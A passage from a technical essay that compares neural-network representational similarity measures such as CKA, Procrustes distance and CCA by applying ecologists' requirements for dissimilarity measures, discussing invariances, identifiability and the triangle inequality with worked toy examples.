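where PR is the participation ratio. Suppose that model Y spreads its variance equally over m patterns, and model X's patterns are all among them. Every qᵢ is then 1/m, and the score depends only on how evenly X spreads its own variance. CKA is √(D₂/m), where D₂ is X's Hill number of order 2. The same substitution gives √(D_½/m) for Procrustes similarity and √(D₀/m) for whitened CKA. For model A and its copy with nine harm neurons, m is 2 and the scores are 0.78, 0.89 and 1. Each measure is sensitive to differences in effective dimensionality at its own order, and CKA uses the order that gives weak patterns the least weight.

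### The requirements one by one

Properties P4 to P12 on Legendre and De Cáceres's list can be restated for representations. The table gives the results for four measures. In it, CCA refers to mean squared CCA, calculated from the directions that are present. Raw Procrustes distance centres the matrices but does not scale them.

| Property | For representations | CKA | Normalised Procrustes | CCA | Raw Procrustes |
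|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | Ignores patterns that both models lack, but rewards shared ones | yes | yes | yes | no |
| P5 | Dissimilarity is largest when nothing is shared | yes | yes | yes | no |
| P6 | Dissimilarity does not fall when one model gains a private pattern | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P7 | Stays the same when every pattern gains a twin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| P8 | Stays the same when both models' activations change units | yes | yes | yes | no |
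| P9 | Has a fixed maximum | yes | yes | yes | no |
| P10 | With equal variances, depends only on proportions shared | yes | yes | yes | no |
| P11 | Stays the same when one model's activations are all rescaled | yes | yes | yes | no |
| P12 | Corrects for undersampling | no | no | no | no |

**Joint absence (P4).** A neuron that gives the same value for every prompt becomes a column of zeros after centring. It adds nothing to XXᵀ, so it does not affect CKA or Procrustes distance. It also adds no direction for CCA, but dividing by the number of neurons instead of the number of directions lowers the CCA score.

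To test the other half of P4, suppose that more prompts reveal a new pattern with a variance of 9 in both model A and model B. CKA rises from 81/82 to 162/163, Procrustes similarity from 9/10 to 18/19, and CCA from 1/2 to 2/3. This half of P4 depends on the two models' activations being of similar size. If one model's activations are ten times as large as the other's, a new pattern of equal variance makes up much of one representation and almost none of the other, and can lower CKA and Procrustes similarity. The chord and Hellinger distances, which Legendre and De Cáceres count as having P4, depend on size in the same way.

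One of the ecologists' reasons for P4 carries over well. A set of n prompts allows n − 1 uncorrelated patterns after centring, so the simple matching coefficient, which counts shared absences as agreement, would depend on the number of prompts. Models A and B would agree on one of three patterns with four prompts, but on 997 of 999 with 1,000 prompts, even if neither model had any new patterns. The argument that a species can be missing from two lakes for opposite reasons has no clear equivalent in neural representations.

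As with the bleached corals, a shared absence can be informative. If two fine-tuned versions of a model have both lost its harm pattern, comparing each version with the original can reveal the loss, but comparing them with each other will not.

**Nothing shared (P5).** Two models share nothing if every neuron in one is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other. XᵀY is then zero, and so are CKA, Procrustes similarity and every canonical correlation. This is possible only if the models' ranks sum to at most n − 1, because otherwise there are not enough orthogonal directions for both.

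Raw Procrustes distance has Orlóci's paradox. Model A is 6.32 away from a copy of itself with all activations tripled, while two one-neuron models that have nothing in common, with activations u1 and u2, are only 1.41 apart.

**Private patterns (P6).** Suppose model X gains a neuron uncorrelated with every neuron in Y. The matrix XᵀY gains a row of zeros, which leaves the numerators of CKA and Procrustes similarity unchanged. Their denominators grow, so similarity falls unless it was already zero.

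CCA also satisfies P6, but only because the requirement allows dissimilarity to stay the same. A model that keeps only the neuron 3·u1 and loses the harm pattern completely has a CKA of 0.994 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.949 with model A, but a mean squared CCA of 1. CCA, like beta-sim, shows no difference when all of one model's patterns are present in the other, so it is a poor choice for detecting the complete loss of a pattern.

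The score also changes abruptly if the lost pattern leaves any residue. If even very weak noise, uncorrelated with harm and topic, replaces the harm neuron, CCA drops from 1 to 0.5. Species richness has the same kind of discontinuity. Real layers nearly always contain some residual noise, so an analyst is more likely to see 0.5, but the result then depends on the software's rule for which directions count as present.

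**Replication and units (P7 to P9).** If every pattern gains an uncorrelated twin with the same variance in each model, CKA, Procrustes similarity and CCA don't change, because the numerator and denominator of each score both double. Copying every neuron also leaves the three scores unchanged. Raw Procrustes distance grows by a factor of √2 in both cases.

Changing the units of all activations has no effect on CKA, normalised Procrustes distance or CCA, and all three have a fixed range.

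Raw Procrustes distance lacks P4, P5, P7, P8 and P9, the same five essential properties that Euclidean distance lacks. The two lists match because, when two models share their patterns, the raw Procrustes distance is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of their variances, and taking square roots of raw counts does not give Euclidean distance any of the missing properties.

**Proportions and total size (P10 and P11).** Legendre and De Cáceres test P10 on presence–absence data. The equivalent for representations is to give every pattern present the same variance. CKA and Procrustes similarity then both equal the Ochiai index, the geometric mean of the proportions of each model's patterns that the two models share. Mean squared CCA equals the larger of the two proportions. Given these proportions, none of the three measures depends on the number of patterns in each model. With unequal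 variances, however, effective dimensionality matters, as shown by the score of 0.78 for two models with the same two patterns.

P11 is the property on which ecologists disagree, and the disagreement carries over too. CKA, normalised Procrustes distance and CCA all treat a checkpoint whose activations have doubled as identical to the original. An analyst who considers the doubling a real change needs a measure that satisfies P8 without P11, as Bray–Curtis does. Dividing the squared raw Procrustes distance by the total variance of both models provides one:

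1 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖² + ‖Y‖²)

This expression has properties P4 to P10 and ranges from 0 to 1. It equals 0.2 when model A is compared with a copy whose activations are doubled. When the variances are equal, it becomes the Sørensen dissimilarity, as Bray–Curtis does on presence–absence data. Raw Procrustes distance is also nonzero for the doubled copy, but its value depends on the units.

**Undersampling (P12).** None of the standard formulas corrects for patterns that a small set of prompts misses or distorts. The ecologists' corrections use counts of individuals, which a layer doesn't have. A statistical correction may still be possible, since Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator of HSIC, the quantity from which CKA is calculated.

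The essential requirements therefore rule out raw Procrustes distance for comparing models, but they do not distinguish between CKA, normalised Procrustes distance and CCA. That choice depends on how much weight weak patterns should have, which Barwell and colleagues would call part of a measure's personality. An analyst could follow Leinster's advice about diversity profiles and plot the similarity against the exponent r. For models A and B, the curve rises from 0.5 at r = 0 to 0.988 at r = 1. For models A and C, which share only the weak harm pattern, it falls from 0.5 to 0.012. The curves separate as soon as r exceeds 0, so the profile shows whether two models differ in their strong patterns or their weak ones.

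### Patterns that partly overlap

The main weakness of the correspondence is that two models rarely have exactly the same patterns. Suppose that model D has neurons 3·v1 and v2, where

v1 = (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2 and v2 = (0, −1, 1, 0)/√2

The strong pattern v1 separates harmful chemistry requests from harmless computing requests, and the weak pattern v2 separates harmful computing requests from harmless chemistry requests. Neither pattern matches topic or harm alone, so an ecologist comparing models A and D by species names would find nothing in common. But v1 is an equal mixture of topic and harm, and v2 is an equal mixture of harm and the reverse of topic, so a linear probe can read harm perfectly from either model.

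The full formula for CKA takes this into account because it adds up the overlaps between every pair of patterns. In terms of shares, it is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ pᵢZᵢⱼqⱼ / √(Σpᵢ² Σqⱼ²), where Zᵢⱼ = (aᵢ·bⱼ)²

and aᵢ and bⱼ are the patterns of the two models. Each overlap Zᵢⱼ between A and D is 1/2, so the numerator is 0.5, the denominator is 0.82 and CKA is 0.61. CCA is 1 because the two models contain the same directions once their variances are ignored.

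Z has the same role as Leinster and Cobbold's table of similarities between species. The numerator is the expected similarity between two units of variance, one drawn from each model. The denominator is the geometric mean of the expected similarities when both units come from the same model. But ecologists have to choose their similarities, whereas the activations determine Z. Patterns within one model are also uncorrelated by construction, so two different patterns can resemble each other only if they come from different models.

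Ecologists have similarly extended their own measures to related species. *A guide through a family of phylogenetic dissimilarity measures among sites* (2015) gives versions of the chord, Hellinger and Ochiai measures that add up differences over the branches of an evolutionary tree, weighted by branch length. Different species on the same branch then contribute to the similarity between their sites. Similarities between species can also come from their traits. *Parametric and structure-aware information theory for multi-scale analysis of composition* (2026) compares plots near the Rutor glacier twice, once by the names of their plant species and once by the functional traits of 45 species.

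Procrustes distance is less closely linked to ecology when patterns overlap only in part. Replacing the shares in the CKA formula with their square roots gives a version of the Hellinger similarity that allows for overlap. Harvey and colleagues prove that Procrustes similarity is never lower than this value, and that the two are equal when the tables K and L commute (KL = LK), which happens when the models share their patterns. For models A and D, the Hellinger version is 0.80 and Procrustes similarity is 0.82. The distance that Harvey and colleagues derive from CKA, the square root of 2(1 − CKA), is the chord distance between the two tables, treated as lists of numbers, even when K and L don't commute.

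The assumption of shared patterns is most realistic for strong patterns. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks from different random starts to sort images into ten classes. The networks agreed on the patterns with the largest variances, but they shared far fewer directions than each layer had dimensions. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, they estimated that about ten directions were shared, one for each class. The simplified formulas are therefore a reasonable guide to what dominates a CKA score, but they are of little use for understanding weak patterns in real networks.

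The list of patterns can also be ambiguous within one model. If topic and harm had equal variance in model A, any rotation of the pair would fit the data equally well, so v1 and v2 would be equally valid principal patterns. CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA give the same result whichever pair the software returns, but treating the individual patterns as real units, as species are, would be a mistake. The patterns also change with the prompts, whereas a species remains the same species when an ecologist surveys another field.

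### Rare species and weak patterns

A rare species may matter a great deal to a conservationist, but because it has few individuals, it usually contributes little to the site's total activity and is easy to miss. A weak pattern in a neural representation need not be hard to detect or have little effect. The linear probe that reads harm in model A would still make no errors if the topic variance rose from 9 to 100, although harm would then account for less than 1% of the variance. Later layers can also amplify a weak pattern by using larger weights.

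Evidence from neuroscience suggests that this is a practical problem. Cloos and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could read the experimental variables from the random numbers they had adjusted to resemble monkey recordings. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the movement of dots. The adjusted data reached a CKA near 1 with the recordings, but the classifier could identify which of the two the monkey was attending to less accurately from the adjusted data than from the recordings.

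The score at which the classifier could read this information also varied between measures and datasets. In one dataset, the score needed to recover 90% of the available information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For a rescaled Procrustes score, it was about 0.5 in that dataset but above 0.8 in another. So even when a measure has a fixed maximum, as P9 requires, a score of 0.8 can mean different things in different comparisons.

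The ecologists' requirements cannot solve this problem because they weight each species by its abundance and leave open only how strong that weighting is. Setting r to 0 removes the weighting, but noise then counts as much as everything else. An analyst who knows which pattern matters, such as harm, has to add a requirement specific to that pattern.

### What machine learning has borrowed from ecology

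The two fields already share some mathematical tools. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) cites a paper on using Procrustes analysis to study variation in ecological communities. But machine-learning researchers who have borrowed ecologists' requirements have mostly applied them to the diversity of datasets, which is a property of one dataset rather than a comparison between two models.

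Researchers in natural language processing have reached a stage similar to the one Hurlbert criticised. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) examined 308 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in their titles and found 188 that measured diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. They sorted each measure by whether it reflects the number of categories, the balance between them or how different they are, and about half of the measures fit none of these dimensions. They urge language researchers to debate which properties a measure should have, as ecologists did.

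Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, go further by testing a measure against stated axioms. Their method represents each item in a dataset as a point and gradually connects nearby points. In its simplest version, the score is a quarter of the sum of the squared lengths of the links in the shortest network that joins all the points. They cite Leinster and Cobbold for four axioms:

- Effective size: the score is larger when the points are further apart.
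- Monotonicity: reducing the similarity between points increases the score.
- Twin property: adding an exact duplicate of a point does not change the score.
- Symmetry: the order of the points does not matter.

Unlike the ecologists' effective numbers, PLDiv has no fixed value for n completely different items, because doubling all distances multiplies its score by four. It therefore measures spread rather than the number of distinct items.

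The twin property is also stronger than Leinster and Cobbold's requirement about merging identical species, because adding a duplicate to a dataset changes the items' shares. If a dataset has two completely different items and gains a copy of one, Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 2 falls from 2 to 1.8, while PLDiv stays the same. A developer looking for redundant training data may prefer a measure that falls when an item is duplicated. Ba and colleagues describe the axioms as consistency checks that do not guarantee usefulness.

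Their paper also discusses the Vendi Score, an earlier measure of dataset diversity based on spectral entropy. It is the published measure closest to effective dimensionality, since both summarise the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between items. The main difference is that the Vendi Score gives every item the same similarity to itself, whereas XXᵀ gives a larger self-similarity to prompts that produce stronger activations.

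Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, comes closer to comparing representations. Miller uses the logarithm of Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 1 as an entropy and studies how it changes when a map turns one set of states into another. The entropy cannot rise if the map never makes two states less similar, and any fall then measures how many distinctions the map has lost.

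In Miller's example, three states lie in a row and their similarity halves with each step. If a map merges the first two, the new state takes the larger of their similarities to the third, which is 1/2. With equal probabilities for the original states, the effective number of distinguishable states falls from 1.64 to 1.29. This result could apply to a layer that merges prompts that an earlier layer kept apart. But the user must first decide which prompts count as similar, and the method measures what a single map loses rather than comparing two models.

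## Which transformations of a representation should a measure ignore?

CKA, normalised Procrustes distance and CCA all have the properties that ecologists consider essential, but they ignore different transformations. Researchers have defended three positions on what a measure should ignore: only permutations; rotations, reflections and uniform scaling; or all invertible linear transformations. Each class contains the one before it, and a measure that ignores a larger class treats more pairs of representations as identical. Ignoring translations causes little dispute, because the next layer can cancel a constant shift by changing its bias, the constant it adds to each neuron's input.

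### Rotations and uniform scaling

Kornblith and colleagues start from an argument for ignoring every invertible linear transformation. A layer's activations X usually reach the next layer through a weight matrix W, so the next layer receives XW. If X becomes XA and W becomes A⁻¹W, where A is an invertible matrix, the next layer still receives XAA⁻¹W = XW, and the network computes the same function. Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, concluded that a measure should ignore A.

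Kornblith and colleagues reject that conclusion, partly because of a theorem. Suppose a measure s ignores every invertible linear transformation of its first argument. Let X and Y be any two matrices with n prompts, p neurons and rank n, which requires at least as many neurons as prompts. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. The proof constructs a matrix A that turns X into Y:

1. The n rows of X are linearly independent, so they span n of the p dimensions of activation space. Add p − n rows that span the remaining dimensions. The result is an invertible square matrix, X′.
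2. Extend Y to an invertible square matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

For example, take two prompts and three neurons. Let X have rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let Y have rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Adding (0, 0, 1) to X as a third row gives the identity matrix, and adding (1, −1, 0) to Y as a third row gives Y′. Therefore A = Y′, and XA = Y. The construction works for any two matrices of rank n, however different the models are.

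Centring removes one dimension, so for centred data the problem begins at n − 1 neurons. That means two neurons for the triangles formed by three prompts, and three neurons in the four-prompt example. Suppose one model has neurons 3·u1, u2 and 0.01·u3, and another has 0.01·u1, u2 and 3·u3. Topic dominates the first model and question form dominates the second. CKA between them is 0.012, but CCA is 1, as it would be for any two models with three linearly independent neurons.

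Ignoring more transformations can make a measure less able to distinguish representations. Mutual information ignores every invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. Kornblith and colleagues note that in a fully invertible network, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so the measure cannot distinguish one pair of layers from another.

The theorem is a serious objection for image classifiers, some of which have more neurons in a layer than there are images in the training set. For language models, an analyst can usually avoid the problem by using more prompts. Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens to compare translation transformers. On activations recorded directly after the attention and feed-forward operations, mean squared CCA matched 95.3% of sublayers correctly, and linear CKA matched 86.0%. The theorem therefore shows that CCA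 needs enough data, but not that similarity should depend on how strongly a model represents each pattern.

Their other argument, from training, does address that question. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes what the next layer learns early. If training stops early, stretching can also change the final solution. But rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of training trajectories if the initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent Gaussians.

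Kornblith and colleagues add that the strength of a pattern is consistent between networks. Networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components. The distances between inputs depend mainly on those components and are useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another. In the transformers, the attention and feed-forward sublayers differed in the scale of their features, which CKA detected but CCA could not.

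These are good reasons to consider strength when studying how networks learn, but weaker ones when studying what a finished network computes, since the next layer's weights can compensate for any stretching. The argument for rotations also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the update to each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a rotation can change the course of training.

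### All invertible linear transformations

A stronger case for ignoring all invertible linear transformations comes from research on identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internal workings. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that for a large family of models, the outputs determine the final representation up to a linear transformation. In this family, the probability of label y for input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the list of activations just before the output and g(y) is a vector of output weights for that label. The family includes language models, whose labels are tokens.

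*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives a short proof. Suppose two models, each with m neurons in this final representation, assign the same probability to every token after every input. Choose a reference token r. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and r is f(x)·(g(y) − g(r)), because the normalising constant cancels. Equal probabilities therefore imply

f(x)·(g(y) − g(r)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(r))

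where the primes mark the second model. Now take m tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(r) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. The m equations combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), with the same matrix for every input. The proof assumes that such tokens exist, which requires more tokens than neurons, and that the activations also span all m dimensions, which makes the matrix invertible. Language models with large vocabularies usually have enough tokens.

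A measure that responds to stretching can also indicate a difference between models with identical outputs. Suppose model A's two neurons are its final representation, and a copy of A multiplies the harm neuron's activation by 10 and divides the output weights on that neuron by 10. The outputs do not change and CCA is 1, but Procrustes similarity is 0.58 and CKA is 0.20. For someone who only wants to know whether the models compute the same function, the two lower scores wrongly indicate a difference.

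Separately trained models almost never have identical outputs, so it matters whether similar outputs guarantee similar representations. Whether they do depends on how one measures the difference between outputs. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under the first model. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose representations are far from linearly related.

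This is possible because the KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose two models both give token 1 nearly all the probability. The first gives token 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ and token 3 a probability of 10⁻¹², and the second swaps them. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.000014. Yet token 2 is a million times more likely than token 3 in the first model and a million times less likely in the second, so the two models' activations must be positioned very differently relative to these tokens' output weights.

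The logit distance counts such differences in full. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the model converts them to probabilities, shifted so that they average zero for each input. The squared logit distance d² adds up the squared differences between two models' logits over all tokens, then averages over inputs. For the single input above, it is about 382. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves that

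mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. A small logit distance therefore forces the representations to be almost linearly related, although the guarantee becomes weak when μ is small.

A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee if neither model assigns a probability below some minimum τ. In that case, d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. If τ is one in a million, this factor is about 760 million, so the guarantee has little practical value. A similar but weaker bound holds when only one model meets the condition.

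The same paper tests the effect on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The images show birds from 33 classes, and each bird has one of 33 attribute values, such as a particular crest colour. The teacher learned both the classes and the attributes. After training the students, the researchers checked whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from the students' final representations.

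| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL-trained students classified birds slightly better than the teacher, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their representations with accuracy barely above the chance level of 0.03. Mean CCA reflected this loss. It was less reliable for the other students, whose attribute accuracy was 17 to 20 percentage points below the teacher's despite a mean CCA of 0.99. A high average over directions does not guarantee that every concept is equally easy to recover.

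The identifiability argument applies only to the representation just before the output. In earlier layers, two models can have identical outputs without being linearly related. The paper claims only that measures invariant to linear transformations suit its purpose, not that they are right in general. It also notes that researchers have observed linear similarity between models trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Its weak KL guarantee cannot explain this similarity, and it suggests that the early phases of training may be responsible. If so, Kornblith and colleagues are right to treat training as relevant to similarity.

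### Permutations only

Both positions so far treat the axes of activation space as arbitrary. But many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives the axes a special role. Khosla and Williams use this point to challenge the argument that the next layer's weights can undo any linear transformation. The next layer can undo a rotation of a layer's outputs, but the earlier layer may be unable to produce the rotated outputs.

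The most common example is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1) for one prompt and (1, −2) for another, ReLU returns (1, 0) for both. After a 45-degree rotation, the inputs are (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), and ReLU returns (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No matrix can turn both outputs back into (1, 0), because the second is 1.5 times the first, and multiplying both by the same matrix preserves that ratio. The next layer's weights therefore cannot undo the effect of rotating the inputs to ReLU.

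Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which transformations each nonlinearity allows. An invertible matrix A qualifies if applying it before the nonlinearity σ has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix B after it, so that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for all x. For ReLU, the qualifying matrices are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each neuron. For the sigmoid function, only permutations qualify, and with no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix does. A measure for ReLU layers should therefore ignore the order of neurons and the positive rescaling of each one. The average correlation between matched neurons ignores this rescaling, but the soft matching distance does not.

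To test the theory, Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a trained image classifier, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. The classifier lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with positive rescaling than after a random rotation.

Khosla and Williams tested whether separately trained networks also learn similar axes. They took pairs of image classifiers and gradually rotated one network's activations from its original axes towards a random set. The average correlation between matched neurons fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas it would have stayed the same if the axes were arbitrary. This happened whether the networks differed in random seed, architecture or training images. CKA and Procrustes distance could not have revealed this because they ignore rotation.

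The axes also affect how easily people can interpret a network. Godfrey and colleagues counted the neurons in an image classifier that matched recognisable visual concepts, and found fewer as they rotated the axes. When they removed ReLU from the outputs of the network's residual blocks, rotation no longer reduced the count. But the modified network had far fewer interpretable neurons to begin with, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the axes.

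This evidence shows that the axes matter, but permutations account for only part of the relationship between networks. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another and trained only the connection. When the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, accuracy hardly fell. The networks therefore share information that a one-to-one matching of neurons misses. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which reorders neurons so that separately trained networks can be merged, similarly describes permutation symmetries as "a necessary piece, though not a complete picture".

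In transformers, the allowed transformations depend on the component. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) arranges them in a hierarchy. ReLU layers and attention heads allow permutations with a limited amount of weighted mixing, RMSNorm allows any orthogonal transformation, and purely linear components allow any invertible one. RMSNorm divides a token's activations by their root mean square, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the surrounding weights can compensate for the rotation. Researchers therefore have a reason to preserve the axes when comparing neurons inside a ReLU layer, but that reason does not apply to activations entering RMSNorm.

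Evidence from language models also gives less support for matching neurons. Few neurons in the GPT-2 models had consistent counterparts across seeds, while a single rotation closely aligned the copies of Pythia-70m. A measure that ignored only permutations would show large differences in both cases, even where the models arranged the prompts in much the same way.

### What a linear readout can recover

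As described earlier, Harvey and colleagues interpret CKA and CCA as the average agreement between two models' linear readouts of random targets. They choose each readout's weights w to make its output Xw agree with the target while keeping a penalty small. Apart from constants, the penalty is

a‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖²

where a sets the penalty on large outputs and b the penalty on large weights. Setting a = 0 leads to CKA, and setting b = 0 leads to mean squared CCA. Penalising both gives ridge regression, a standard method for fitting probes, and leads to another published measure called GULP.

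The penalty on the readout determines which transformations the measure ignores. After a rotation of the representation, the readout can produce the same output by rotating its weights, which doesn't change their total size. After an uneven stretch, it may need larger weights to produce the same output, so the stretch can change the measure if the penalty applies to weights, but not if it applies only to outputs.

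Suppose a copy of model A has its harm neuron scaled to a tenth of its size. CCA between the two models is 1. But a ridge readout that minimises the squared error plus ‖w‖² returns the harm pattern at half strength in the original, since 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and at about 1% in the copy, since 0.01/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.01. Both models contain the pattern, but noise in the readout would obscure it much more easily in the copy.

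If a measure finds no difference at all between two models of equal width, its invariances determine what one can conclude about readouts:

| The measure ignores | Example | What a perfect match guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible linear transformations | CCA | A retrained linear readout can recover the same targets from both models, but may need much larger weights for one |
| Orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling | CKA, normalised Procrustes | Retrained readouts also do equally well under a penalty on squared weights, once the penalty allows for overall scale |
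| Permutations | Soft matching on unscaled activations | Readouts restricted to a few neurons also do equally well, once someone matches the neurons |

All three rows assume that someone retrains the readout or rearranges its weights. None of them guarantees that the old weights will work unchanged.

Procrustes distance is not itself an average over readouts, but it limits how far they can differ. Let D² be the average squared difference between the readouts of two models under a penalty on weights, and let P be the Procrustes distance, with both representations scaled to a norm of 1. Harvey and colleagues prove that

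P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

where R is the effective number of directions in which the two tables of prompt similarities differ. For models A and B, P² is 0.2 and R is 2, so D² must be between 0.02 and 0.38. Its actual value is 0.02.

When R is large, D can be small even if P is not. Suppose two models have no patterns in common and each spreads its variance equally over 1,000 patterns. Their Procrustes distance is as large as possible, yet D² is only 2/1,000, because each model returns any one pattern very weakly. The Euclidean distance between species proportions has the same flaw. CKA avoids this flaw by dividing by the strength of the readouts, and gives the two models above a score of 0.

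Harvey and colleagues suggest that a researcher with a specific hypothesis could compare the readouts for one chosen target instead of averaging over random ones. If the target were harm, this comparison would show no agreement between models A and B.

### Matching the measure to the question

The three positions are compatible because they address different questions. The training argument concerns what a later layer would learn from a representation, identifiability concerns what a model's outputs determine, and the argument about axes concerns what individual neurons do. All three are consistent with Klabunde and colleagues' principle that a measure should ignore exactly the changes that make no difference to the question being asked.

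Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well different measures separate 35 vision models into families with the same architecture and type of training. They scored each measure by subtracting the average similarity across families from the average similarity within them, then dividing by the typical spread of the similarities. RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59. Linear regression, which ignores uneven stretching, scored lower. These results favour stricter measures for identifying a model's family. But a researcher who wants to know whether two families contain the same information may need a measure that ignores the features that distinguish them.

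An analyst who does not know in advance which changes matter can use the nesting of the three classes to find out what kind of change occurred. If two representations differ under neuron matching but not under Procrustes distance, they are related by a rotation or reflection, as model A and its rotated copy are. If they differ under Procrustes distance but not under CCA, as with the copy whose harm neuron is ten times as large, they contain the same information at different strengths. If they also differ under CCA, as models A and B do, no invertible linear transformation relates them. The CCA comparison requires more prompts than neurons, because otherwise CCA can give a perfect score to models that have little in common.

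## Must a measure be a true distance?

A measure's invariances determine which pairs of representations count as identical, but not how the scores of different pairs relate to each other. The distance axioms constrain those relationships, which matter once an analyst compares more than two models. Of these axioms, popular measures most often violate the triangle inequality.

### Three models, 45 degrees apart

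Suppose model T has only neuron u1 (topic), model H has only neuron u2 (harm), and model M has both at equal strength. CKA is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 between M and each of the others, and 0 between T and H. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of prompt similarities, so the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees.

| Dissimilarity | T to M | M to H | Sum of both steps | T to H directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
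| 1 − CKA | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Angle, arccos(CKA) | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° |
| Chord distance, √(2(1 − CKA)) | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.531 | 1.414 |
| 1 − mean squared CCA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under 1 − CKA, the distance from T to H through M is shorter than the direct distance, which violates the triangle inequality. The angle and the chord distance satisfy it. (*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) uses the chord distance without the factor of 2.) CCA gives the most extreme violation. Because M contains everything in T and H, its distances to both are zero, even though T and H have nothing in common.

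Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but the squared version that Ding and colleagues report does not. The squared distance is 0.586 for each of the two steps, a total of 1.172, but 2 for the direct comparison.

Williams and colleagues explain why the triangle inequality matters for clustering. If two models are both close to a third, an algorithm may put all three in one group, but only the inequality guarantees that the first two are also fairly close to each other. The inequality also lets a search skip comparisons. If one model is 60 degrees from a reference model and another is 10 degrees from it, we know the two are at least 50 degrees apart without comparing them directly.

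Using 1 − s as the distance, where s is Procrustes similarity, produced violations of the triangle inequality in real data. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. In the first layer of a collection of image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs were. RSA with Spearman's rank correlation produced violations for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. Violations are more likely when many representations are similar, because the cosine hardly changes near an angle of zero and so understates small steps. For the brain regions, replacing 1 − s with the angle also changed the hierarchical clustering, and the two trees had a similarity of about 85%.

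### Building a distance from allowed alignments

Williams and colleagues give a general recipe for distances that they call generalized shape metrics. The analyst first puts all the representations in a common form, for example by centring them and padding the narrower ones with zeros. The analyst then chooses a set G of allowed alignments and takes the smallest distance that any of them achieves:

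d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖, over all T in G

The result satisfies the axioms if G is a group of isometries. G is a group if it includes the alignment that changes nothing, the inverse of each of its alignments, and the alignment produced by performing any two of them in succession. An isometry is an alignment that preserves distances.

The proof of the triangle inequality shows what each condition contributes. Let T₁ be the best alignment of Z with X, and T₂ the best alignment of Y with Z. Then

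d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YT₂T₁‖ ≤ ‖X − ZT₁‖ + ‖ZT₁ − YT₂T₁‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)

The first step holds because T₂T₁ is in the group, though it may not be the best alignment of Y with X. The second is the ordinary triangle inequality for matrices. The last holds because T₁ preserves distances, so removing it from both terms changes nothing. Linear regression fails these conditions because it allows weights that shrink or erase directions.

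Permutations and rotations both qualify. Invertible linear transformations don't, because they can stretch, but an analyst can still make a measure invariant to them by whitening the matrices first and then allowing only rotations. Each of the three positions on invariance therefore has a corresponding true distance, so the axioms cannot settle the dispute between them.

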